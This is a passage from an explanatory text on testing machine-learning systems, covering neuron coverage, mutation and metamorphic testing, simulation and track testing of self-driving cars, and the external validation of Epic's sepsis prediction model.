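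Pei and colleagues also built a tool, DeepXplore, that generates test inputs. It starts with several networks trained for the same task and an input that they all classify the same way. It then picks one network and changes the input in small steps to lower that network's score for the original class, keep the other networks' scores for that class high, and activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. When the networks classify the changed input differently, the tool saves it as a test. The user can restrict the changes, for example to darkening an image or adding specks that look like dirt on the lens.

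DeepXplore found thousands of errors in 15 neural networks for tasks such as recognising objects, steering a car and detecting malicious software, at an average of one per second on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right, towards the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. The inputs DeepXplore generated had about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs.

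These results show that DeepXplore finds errors, but not that neuron coverage helps it find them. The tool searches directly for disagreement between networks, and it might have found just as many errors without using neuron coverage.

### Does higher coverage reveal more failures?

More refined coverage measures divide the possible outputs of neurons into many small regions and count how many the tests reach. In a preliminary experiment reported in the short paper *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these regions, while natural inputs were very sparse. They concluded that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the deliberate search for adversarial examples.

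Another weakness of early experiments was that researchers tried to show that coverage responds to adversarial examples by adding them to a test set and observing that coverage rose, but adding any inputs can raise coverage. Chen, Yan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020), using a measure that divides each neuron's output range into 1,000 sections and counts the sections reached. A set of 5,000 ordinary photographs reached 58.5% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised this to 63.8%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.5%.

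Chen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with test sets of equal size, using nine combinations of model and data. For each combination, set size and method of generating adversarial inputs, they made 500 test sets, mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. They checked whether sets with higher coverage contained more inputs that the model got wrong. For the five measures based on counting neurons or their output ranges, coverage generally had no moderate or strong positive correlation with the number of such inputs.

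In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised neuron coverage and observed what else changed. They took two standard programs for generating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity evenly across the neurons of a layer. By varying this term's weight, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks that recognise digits, classify photographs or steer a car.

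For each test set, they measured the share of altered images that the network got wrong, how natural the images looked according to two automatic measures, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. For each property, they calculated 64 correlations with coverage, and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations with coverage |
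|---|---|---|
| Share of images the network gets wrong | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of the answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues showed in one test that neuron coverage can rise without the tests becoming more thorough. They started with 300 handwritten digits, 30 of each kind, all of which the network recognised, and altered them until coverage was about 40% higher. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as "8". Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so the program that altered the images raised coverage by making other digits resemble an 8.

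The experiment is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, but weaker evidence about test sets that people collect in the ordinary way. The added term competed with the attack, whose average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at the highest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation and don't claim that coverage is useless.

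A third group asked whether coverage helps developers improve a model. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared tests generated to raise coverage with ordinary adversarial attacks. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), retraining on the coverage-driven tests raised coverage without a corresponding rise in the models' quality, and a standard attack was more effective than the coverage-driven method.

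### Better coverage measures

Supporters of coverage replied that neurons were the wrong thing to count. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, use the importance of a network's individual components to assess the diversity of a test set. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) accepts that earlier criteria correlate little with the quality of a test set, and attributes this to their focus on single neurons. It proposes Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer vary and how strongly its neurons vary together. NLC outperformed earlier measures in its inventors' experiments.

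Kim and colleagues re-examined NLC in 2026 and questioned whether it measures coverage at all. Adding a test should never reduce coverage, because the earlier tests have still been run. But NLC relies on variance, which can fall when tests are added. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

NLC ignores any test that doesn't raise its value, so the result depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the program keeps all four tests and returns 62.5, but if +10 and −10 come first, it ignores the other two and returns 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the image collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet 20 times each for three networks. The lowest value was between 0.8% and 4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and between 7.5% and 10.4% below it on ImageNet. A laboratory that doesn't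 fix the order can therefore get different results from the same images and network.

The critics also found that a network's last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, although NLC is supposed to represent all layers. Because NLC has no maximum, testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, had helped to introduce a competing measure, but anyone can check the order effect by shuffling the images.

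Even a perfect coverage measure could miss features absent from the training data, because a network has neurons only for features it learned in training. If its training images contain no snow, a test set without snow can activate every neuron. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) therefore warns that high coverage may only show that the test set shares the biases of the training set. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon and Fleming, 2019) reported that new corner-case errors can appear even after coverage reaches 100%.

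Research on coverage has continued anyway. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still starts from the analogy with program code, where a tester who runs more statements is more likely to find a problem.

### Planting faults by changing the training

Mutation testing measures fault detection directly. In conventional software, a tool makes many copies of a program and plants a small mistake in each, for instance by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". It then runs the tests on each altered copy, called a mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails, and the share of mutants killed measures how good the tests are.

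Many realistic mistakes in a learned component occur before or during training. A developer may mislabel some images, leave out a group of them, or choose a bad learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. A tool that plants such a fault has to retrain the network. But training starts from random values and usually processes the images in random order, so two networks trained by the same correct program also give different outputs. If the tool counted every difference as a detected fault, it would flag fault-free networks too.

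Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella introduced DeepCrime in 2021, a mutation tool based on real faults that developers had made. It trains several copies of a model with a fault and several without, and counts the fault as detected only if the difference between the two groups' results on the test set is statistically significant and large enough.

Suppose a sound training program produces detectors with an average accuracy of 95.0%, and a faulty one produces detectors with an average of 94.5%. For both programs, accuracy varies between trained copies with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If a tester trained one copy with each program, the copy from the faulty program would score higher about 19% of the time. Two copies from the sound program would differ by more than half a point about 38% of the time. With 20 copies from each, the standard error of the difference between the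 averages is 0.4 × √(2/20), or about 0.13 points. The fault's effect is almost four times as large, so the tester can detect it reliably.

Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to check an assumption behind the evaluation of the coverage measure NLC. NLC's inventors had ranked test sets by how good they believed them to be, and judged coverage measures by whether they reproduced this ranking. The ranking placed ordinary test images above images with small adversarial changes that don't alter the network's answer. Kim and colleagues generated 101 mutants for CIFAR-10. The ordinary images killed 44 of them and the altered images killed 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the assumption that they are worse.

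CIFAR-10's standard test images did not reveal 57 of the 101 planted faults, a detection rate of about 44%. Some of the missed faults may have had no effect on the trained networks, so the detection rate for harmful faults could be higher. Still, few other results in this field come as close to answering the second laboratory question, which is how often a method catches known faults.

This is hard to apply to a car, partly because the statistical comparison concerns a training program, while the carmaker installs one trained copy. In the example above, a copy from the faulty program would outscore one from the sound program almost a fifth of the time, so its accuracy alone would not reveal the fault. The comparison also requires many training runs. With 20 copies each, 101 mutants need more than 2,000, which is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a large language model that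 takes weeks or months to train. Some tools avoid retraining by changing the fitted values of a finished network, but no developer makes that kind of mistake.

The planted faults also need to resemble real ones. Kim and colleagues write that there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks, and recommend using planted faults until one exists.

### When nobody knows the right answer

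Mutation testing still needs labelled images, which are expensive to produce. For some inputs, even experts can't easily provide a label. Pei and colleagues give the example of a security professional who has to run a suspicious file to find out whether it is malicious. Software testers use the term "oracle problem" for cases like this, where they can run a test but have no practical way to decide whether the output is right.

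DeepXplore uses other networks as the oracle. If one steering network turns left and two turn right, at least one of them is probably wrong. This check misses a fault when all the networks make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same images.

Metamorphic testing needs only one system. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and checks whether it does. For a network *f* that calculates a steering angle from an image *x*, a tester might require that

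|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ 2°,

where *x*′ is a slightly darker version of *x*. The tester doesn't need to know the correct angle for either image. The network that turned towards the guardrail would have failed this test.

The relation holds only if changing the input doesn't alter the correct answer, and a program that searches for failures can easily change the input too much. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the public versions of DeepXplore and of DeepTest, which uses metamorphic relations to test steering networks. Many of the resulting images were completely white but were still labelled with the steering angle of the original road scene. No person or program could steer by such an image, so a different angle from the network isn't evidence of a fault.

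A system that is badly wrong, such as a network that always steers straight ahead, can pass a metamorphic test, just as it can be proved locally robust. The tolerance matters too, since a limit of 0.1° would produce many false alarms and a limit of 20° would miss most faults.

Language models make the oracle problem worse, because many different answers can be correct and the same question can produce a different answer each time. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) discusses an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software. A tester could ask the assistant several versions of a question about when a trial participant must return for a check-up, and require the same dates each time. Zhou describes a related method, SelfCheckGPT, which looks for invented statements by comparing a model's answer with variations of it. Both methods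 can expose mistakes that vary between answers, but an assistant that gives the same wrong dates every time will pass.

Metamorphic relations are also useful after a supplier updates its language model or after the documents that the model searches change, which Zhou lists as another source of instability. The hospital or research company can then repeat its stored questions and look for answers that have changed, but it still has to decide whether each change is an improvement.

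### Generated tests that are not valid

Programs that generate tests often report how many failures they found, but a failure matters only if the input could occur in use and the test's expected answer is correct. White road images are an extreme case of this common problem.

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2023) examined five test generators on three classification tasks. They counted an input as valid if it was recognisable as part of the task, such as an image that still looks like a digit. Two automatic checkers judged 84% of the generated inputs valid. The checkers agreed with 220 human assessors 78% of the time, so the 84% is only an approximate guide to what people would accept. The checkers had more trouble with images that are rich in detail, as road scenes are. Some valid inputs also no longer matched their expected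 label. For example, if a generator turns a 4 into a clear 9, a network that answers "9" is correct even though the expected label is still 4.

Invalid inputs can account for most of the reported failures even when they make up a modest share of the tests. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 images, of which 1,600 are invalid, and a network is marked wrong on 5% of the valid images and 60% of the invalid ones. Of the 1,380 reported failures, 960 (70%) come from invalid images. A developer who retrains the network on all 1,380 would be using mostly images that it will never receive in use.

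Restricting the generator to small changes doesn't fully solve this. Harel-Canada and colleagues compared their own test sets, which stayed close to the original images, with those from DeepXplore and DeepTest, using a standard score for how far a collection of images departs from the originals. The average score was 458 times higher for DeepXplore and 3,887 times higher for DeepTest. But tests limited to small changes leave out snow and dusk, as do proofs of local robustness.

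### Choosing which inputs to label

A carmaker's test vehicles may record millions of images, far more than annotators can label. Test prioritisation ranks unlabelled inputs so that annotators start with those the network is most likely to get wrong.

Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo introduced in 2019, looks for "surprising" inputs. It records the outputs of the neurons in one layer for all the training data, then measures how unusual the outputs for a new input are. One version estimates how often similar patterns occurred in training. Another finds the nearest training example of the predicted class and compares its distance from the new input with its distance from the nearest example of any other class. Surprise coverage uses these scores to measure how much of the range from familiar to surprising a test set spans.

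The surprise-based approach has held up better than neuron coverage, but not completely. The surprise paper is marked "Results Reproduced" in the programme of the conference where Li and colleagues presented their criticism. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, the frequency-based version of surprise coverage had a moderate to very strong positive correlation with the share of failing or adversarial inputs for more than half of the nine combinations of model and data. However, its performance was unstable and depended on settings such as the choice of layer and the limits of the range. Chen and colleagues found no guidance for choosing these limits and had to ask the inventors.

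Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, reproduced some of the original results on handwritten digits. They also found that retraining the same network with different random values can change the scores considerably, a problem that earlier work had overlooked. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same instructions, train equally accurate networks, and select different images for labelling.

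Much simpler methods do at least as well. Most classifiers assign a probability to each class, and DeepGini, a method by Feng and colleagues, ranks inputs by

1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₖ²),

where *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the probabilities of the *k* classes. An image with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.185, while one with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 scores 0.655, so annotators label the second image first. Weiss and Tonella (2022) tested this in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, a replication with 32,200 trained models. They confirmed that DeepGini outperforms neuron coverage and surprise coverage. But simply ranking the images by the probability of the most likely class, which here also puts the second image first, worked equally well.

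Prioritisation finds failures with less labelling, but it doesn't measure how often they occur. If annotators label the 1,000 least certain images out of 100,000 and find 300 errors, the 30% error rate applies only to those 1,000, and the number of errors in the other 99,000 is unknown. A carmaker also needs a random sample to estimate the overall rate. Without one, it may never label the images in which the detector missed a person with high confidence.

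## Simulation and physical trials

A carmaker can't work out how often its car would hit someone by testing the detector on labelled images, even a random sample of them. The detector may miss a child in one image and find her in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, or it may keep missing her until the car can no longer stop. The carmaker therefore has to test the whole system as it drives. Most of this driving takes place in simulators, because real children can't be put in the road for a test.

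### From a scenario to a score

A scenario describes a situation and how it develops over time. Testers usually leave some of its details open as parameters, and choosing a value for each parameter gives one test. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pedestrian crossing in front of a car with three parameters: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian starts walking.

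The simulator runs the test in small steps, often 0.05 seconds long. At each step it calculates what the car's sensors would register and passes this to the driving software. The software returns steering, throttle and braking commands, and the simulator moves the car accordingly. Engineers call this closed-loop testing, because every command changes what the software receives next. Unlike testing on a fixed set of images, it can reveal small steering errors that build up until the car leaves its lane.

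After the run, a fitness function reduces the result to a number, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, and a threshold determines whether the car passes or fails. In the pedestrian scenario, the car fails if it comes within 1 metre of the pedestrian while still moving. This oracle needs no annotators, because the simulator stores everyone's exact position. But a poorly chosen threshold can let unsafe behaviour pass. With the 1-metre threshold, for example, a car that misses the pedestrian by 1.1 metres at 50 km/h still passes.

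If testers draw parameter values in proportion to how often they occur on real roads, the share of failed runs estimates the failure rate. The zero-failure bound applies as before, so showing that failures are rare still requires a very large number of runs.

### Searching for failures

Testers often want to find failures quickly rather than estimate how common they are. They can use falsification, a search for scenarios in which the system violates a requirement. In SimFusion's pedestrian tests, the search starts with 20 scenarios spread over the parameter ranges. It favours those in which the car came closest to a dangerous collision, combines their parameter values, changes some values slightly, and runs the new scenarios. It repeats these steps for three hours. If a pedestrian who starts walking when the car is 20 metres away leaves a gap of 2 metres, and one who starts when it is 18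 metres away leaves a gap of 1.2 metres, the search will try more distances of about 18 metres or less.

Adaptive stress testing searches for a sequence of disturbances during the run, such as sensor errors or changes in a pedestrian's pace, that leads to a crash. A learning program chooses a disturbance at each step. It receives a reward if the car crashes and a penalty for each disturbance, with larger penalties for less likely disturbances. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, the penalties for independent disturbances add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The most probable route to a crash therefore gives the highest total reward. For example, a crash that requires four independent disturbances, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so it gives a lower total reward than a crash that requires one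 disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000. These probabilities come from the tester's model, which may be wrong.

The number of failures that a search finds does not measure the software's failure rate, because it depends on which tests the search runs. Sorokin and colleagues tested the same driving software in the same pedestrian scenario with several search methods, and confirmed the failures in the same detailed simulator. About 20% of the tests failed with one method and 60% with another. Across six repetitions of the first method, the share ranged from 10% to 39%.

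A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The zero-failure bound doesn't apply, because the search doesn't sample at random from the scenarios the car will meet. Vin and colleagues point out that falsification is useful for finding counterexamples but gives no probabilistic guarantee.

### Weighting the difficult cases

Testers who deliberately include extra difficult situations can still estimate a failure rate by importance sampling, the weighting technique mentioned earlier for tests with extra snow:

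estimated failure rate = (*w*₁*F*₁ + *w*₂*F*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ) / *n*,

where *F*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it passes. The weight *w*ᵢ is the share of that kind of situation in use, divided by its share in the test.

Suppose a hard situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, makes up 1% of use, but a carmaker devotes half of its 10,000 simulated runs to it.

| | Hard situation | Everything else |
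|---|---|---|
| Share of use | 1% | 99% |
| Runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Weight of each run | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Failures | 50 | 0 |
| Estimated contribution to the failure rate | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit on the contribution | 0.00013 | 0.0006 |

Without weights, 50 failures in 10,000 runs would suggest a failure rate of 0.5%, which is 50 times the weighted estimate of 0.01%, or one failure in 10,000 encounters. However, 5,000 easy runs without a failure only show that the failure rate in easy encounters is below about 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The true overall rate could therefore be about 0.07%, seven times the weighted estimate, and nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the easy runs.

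The carmaker would have done better to use 1,000 runs for the hard situation and 9,000 for the rest. If the hard runs still failed 1% of the time, the upper limits would be about 0.00017 for the hard situation and 0.00033 for the rest, for a total of 0.0005. Because the easy runs carry so much weight, a single failure among the original 5,000 would also have tripled the estimate, from 0.0001 to 0.0003.

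The accuracy of the weights depends on the carmaker's figures for how often each situation occurs on real roads. If the hard situation makes up 3% of use instead of 1%, its contribution is three times as large.

### Simulating only what a proof leaves open

Testers can also save runs by skipping situations that a proof already covers. ScenicProver, the tool with contracts for an emergency-braking car, does this. In that example, the manufacturers' guarantees for the radar and the laser both hold in 35% of the scenes the simulator generates. A proof shows that the distance estimate is accurate in those scenes, so Vin and colleagues had to simulate only the other 65%.

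In one study, eight hours of simulation combined with sensor guarantees showed with 99.8% confidence that a car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Without the sensor guarantees, eight hours of simulation supported a lower bound of only 91.55%, which the combined method exceeded after 15 minutes.

The second example is a drone that flies along a wall in the wind. It must avoid the wall and the floor but move closer when it is too far from them. It estimates its position from satellite signals and from a camera combined with motion sensors. The assumed guarantees apply only with good satellite reception and light wind, and they cover 53% of the scenes. After eight hours, the lower limit on the probability of success was 99.81% instead of 99.61%, both with 99.9% confidence.

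The upper limit on failures fell from 8.45% to 5.41% for the car and from 0.39% to 0.19% for the drone, roughly in proportion to the share of scenes that still needed simulation. This reduction is useful, but proofs that cover half the scenes won't make an infeasible test feasible.

Vin and colleagues spent considerable time writing the proofs for the car by hand. For the drone, they used Claude Code, which wrote the proofs in a few minutes. This was safe because Lean, a proof-checking program, verified each one.

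Besides the sensor guarantees, Vin and colleagues assumed that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. ScenicProver adds up the components' failure limits, so this assumption contributes one percentage point of the car's 5.41% failure limit. More simulation cannot remove that point. The guarantee applies to the simulated car, and they leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

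### Identical runs with different verdicts

Tests in simulators are less repeatable than tests on a fixed set of images. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports repeated runs of randomly generated tests in five combinations of simulator and driving software. The share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others ranged from 1% to 74%, depending on the combination and the requirement. In two runs of the same test, the car avoided a bicycle in the first and hit it in the second.

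Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found the same problem more recently in a standard benchmark. For *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, they repeated 220 short scenarios in CARLA, a detailed simulator widely used by researchers. Each scenario contains one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian emerging from between parked cars. The verdict changed between runs in 43.6% of the scenarios, although neither the scenario nor the driving software had changed. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), reported a figure of over 31%. The requirement that the car must not collide with other vehicles was among the most affected.

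In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave different verdicts. The driving software and the scenarios also differed, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows that simulated driving can be almost fully repeatable.

One likely cause of the variation is that CARLA runs on a game engine. Game engines do many calculations in parallel to produce images quickly, and the order in which they finish can vary. A tiny difference in the car's position then changes the next camera image, which changes the next steering command, and so on. Osikowicz and colleagues found considerable variation within the first ten seconds.

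A carmaker that runs each scenario once can miss failures. If the car fails a scenario in 20% of repetitions, it has an 80% chance of passing a single run, but only an 11% chance of passing all ten if the scenario is run ten times. Amini and colleagues compared random tests that ran each scenario once with tests that ran each one several times and kept the worst result. The repeated tests found between 12 and 888 more failures.

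However, repeating the simulation doesn't turn the 20% into a real-world probability. A tester can imitate the variation in real traffic by drawing pedestrians' reactions from a measured distribution, and can make the draw repeatable by recording the random seed, the number used to start it. Variation from a game engine has no such connection to real traffic, and some of the resulting runs are physically implausible. In one, a car that had previously driven normally left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

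### Simulators that disagree

If several simulators produce the same result, a flaw in one of them seems less likely to have caused it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes tests of three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same system stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in the other two.

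MultiSim is a search tool that runs every scenario in two simulators and favours scenarios that fail in both. A failure counted as valid if it occurred in all three simulators used in the study. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method, which searches in two simulators separately and then combines the results, reached 65%.

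The agreement rule helps developers avoid spending time on faults in the simulator. But a failure that appears in only one simulator may still be real if the others don't model the effect that causes it. For example, if only one of the three simulators reproduces glare from a low sun, the rule would discard every failure that glare causes. All three may also omit the same effect, so their agreement doesn't establish that they match real road conditions.

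SimFusion combines a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario, the fast simulator gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles and simplifies the car's motion, while the detailed one simulates a laser sensor and the vehicle's physics. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

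These percentages make the agreement look better than it is, because most of it concerns scenarios in which nothing went wrong. Failures occurred in both simulators in only 1.7% of all scenarios, while the simulators disagreed in more than 20%. They therefore agreed in fewer than one in ten of the scenarios where at least one showed a failure. In a scenario where another car cuts in, none of the 3,675 tests run by searches in the fast simulator produced a failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures each.

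SimFusion uses paired runs from a fast simulator and a detailed one to train a classifier that predicts whether the two will agree. It runs a scenario in the fast simulator if agreement seems likely, and in the detailed one otherwise. In the same amount of time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search using only the detailed simulator, with 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator.

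The fast simulator also missed failures. When the researchers reran a sample of its passed scenarios in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the pedestrian tests and 16% failed in the lane-change tests, which used the other driving system. Developers can tolerate this when looking for bugs, because the search still finds more of them, but not when citing the passed runs as evidence of safety.

### The same software on a real car

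In these experiments, "confirmed" means confirmed by a more detailed simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, where a simulator misses failures that occur in reality, from false alarms, where it produces failures that don't. Researchers can measure both by running the same software in a simulator and on a physical vehicle.

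In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving systems using a small-scale car on indoor tracks. The car had a camera and a depth sensor, and a motion-capture system recorded its position. One driving system was an end-to-end neural network, which turns camera images directly into driving commands. The other was a modular system, which locates obstacles with the depth sensor and then plans a path around them.

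Two mixed set-ups fall between pure simulation and an ordinary drive. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the real car moves around the track while its software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, a program adds virtual objects, such as an obstacle, to real sensor data before the software receives it. On an easy track, both systems passed every run in every set-up. The table shows how many runs failed in the harder tests.

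| Driving system and test | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles on and after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles on and after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

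In the first test, simulation predicted failures of the end-to-end system that did not occur in the physical trials, but in the unfamiliar room it missed failures that did occur. A carmaker therefore couldn't correct the simulator's results by assuming that it is always too strict or always too lenient, even for one driving system.

To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers also gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles instead of the sensor's measurements. The system then passed all eight runs, both in simulation and on the real car, so the failures came from perception. The simulated car travelled 30% further than the real one with the same throttle commands, and its left turns were 45% tighter, but these errors didn't change the pass-or-fail results in this test.

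With so few runs, a split as uneven as 0 failures in 8 and 4 failures in 8 would occur about 8% of the time even if the modular system were equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality. The match between mixed reality and the real car is also uncertain, because 4 failures in 8 runs are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. The result for the end-to-end system on the bend is much clearer. These results don't show how large the differences would be for a full-size car outdoors.

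Mixed reality best reproduced the verdicts of the physical trials because most of each image was real. But capturing real images means the tester still needs the car, the place and the time to drive every run, which removes much of simulation's advantage.

Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. They said shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour were costly or difficult to reproduce.

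Research has concentrated on making simulations more realistic. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that 76% were attempts to reduce it. Only 61 studies reported more than one kind of measurement, for example of both the sensor data and the car's behaviour. Measuring only the realism of images does not show whether a change affects the test result, because a more realistic image may leave the result the same and a difference that no person would notice may alter it.

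### Credibility rules and track tests

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. It lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulator is valid for the scenarios concerned and compare its results with physical tests.

The UN's New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving combines simulation with tests on tracks and public roads, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring of vehicles after release. Under its guidelines, assessors should judge a simulator by five properties: what it can model, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its algorithms and data are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended purpose. UN negotiators have built on this method in their work on a regulation for automated driving systems in general.

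These properties cover most of the problems in the experiments above, as long as assessors apply them to the test verdict as well as to the simulated physics. For example, a manufacturer that compared only braking distances would not have discovered that its simulated images made the end-to-end system leave the track.

Track tests supply physical measurements to compare with simulation results. They use real sensors, tyres and brakes, and testers can repeat a situation under controlled conditions. Testers can also check whether a failure found in simulation happens in a real car, at least if a soft dummy can stand in for any pedestrian involved.

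A carmaker can't run large numbers of track tests. The real failure rate is at most the probability that a run fails in simulation plus the probability that it passes in simulation but would fail in reality. Suppose the carmaker picks 300 scenarios at random from those that passed in simulation, and the car passes all of them on the track. The second probability is then at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Even after a million simulated runs without a failure, the carmaker could claim only that the real failure rate is at most about 1%. To show a rate of at most one in 10,000 this way, it would need about 30,000 track runs without a failure, as many as it would need without a simulator.

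Manufacturers can learn more from each track run by comparing its measurements with the simulation's, rather than only comparing pass or fail results. If the simulated stopping distance is within 0.3 metres of the measured one in 50 varied runs, and the simulated car stops at least 2 metres short of the pedestrian, an error in stopping distance is unlikely to change the result from pass to fail. This argument assumes that the error stays about as small in scenarios that nobody has driven. It is more convincing for brakes, because engineers understand their physics well, than for a neural network's response to an unfamiliar image.

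A track also limits which situations testers can create. They can spray water on the road, but they can't easily produce a snowstorm at dusk or a crowd of pedestrians who react to the car and to one another. If the manufacturer knows the scenarios in advance, it can adjust the car to pass them. An assessor can make this harder by varying speeds and positions without notice, but the car will still meet situations on public roads that no one thought to test.

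## Performance measured in use

Once a system is in use, its owner can compare its performance with what was expected from testing. Two of the fullest public records concern the driverless taxis of Waymo, a US company, and a program that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives.

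### From old records to live use

A hospital considering a sepsis program can gather evidence about it in several ways, which differ in whether the data are old or new and whether the program can influence what happens to patients.

| Method | What the hospital does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Runs the program on past records from a hospital that took no part in its development | Whether its accuracy carries over to other patients | Whether it works on live data, and how staff respond |
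| Shadow mode | Lets the program score current patients without showing anyone the scores | Accuracy on live data, undisturbed by the program's own effects | Whether alerts would help |
| Prospective trial | Fixes a plan, then follows new patients, ideally with alerts for a randomly chosen half | Effects on treatment and survival | Results elsewhere or in later years |
| Monitoring after release | Keeps comparing alerts with outcomes | Gradual decline and rare failures | What would have happened without the program |

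External validation is only part of validation in the ISO sense, because a hospital needs fewer deaths as well as accurate scores. A program in shadow mode might correctly predict sepsis only in patients the nurses had already identified, so its alerts would have changed nothing.

Shadow mode is more limited for a car, because if the shadow software would have braked and the human driver did not, the recording cannot show where the car would have been a second later. Shadow mode is therefore better suited to testing a detector than software that drives, since the recording can show whether the detector found or missed a pedestrian.

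### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic records software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Developers usually report the accuracy of such a model as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model.

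In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside validations of the model's first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

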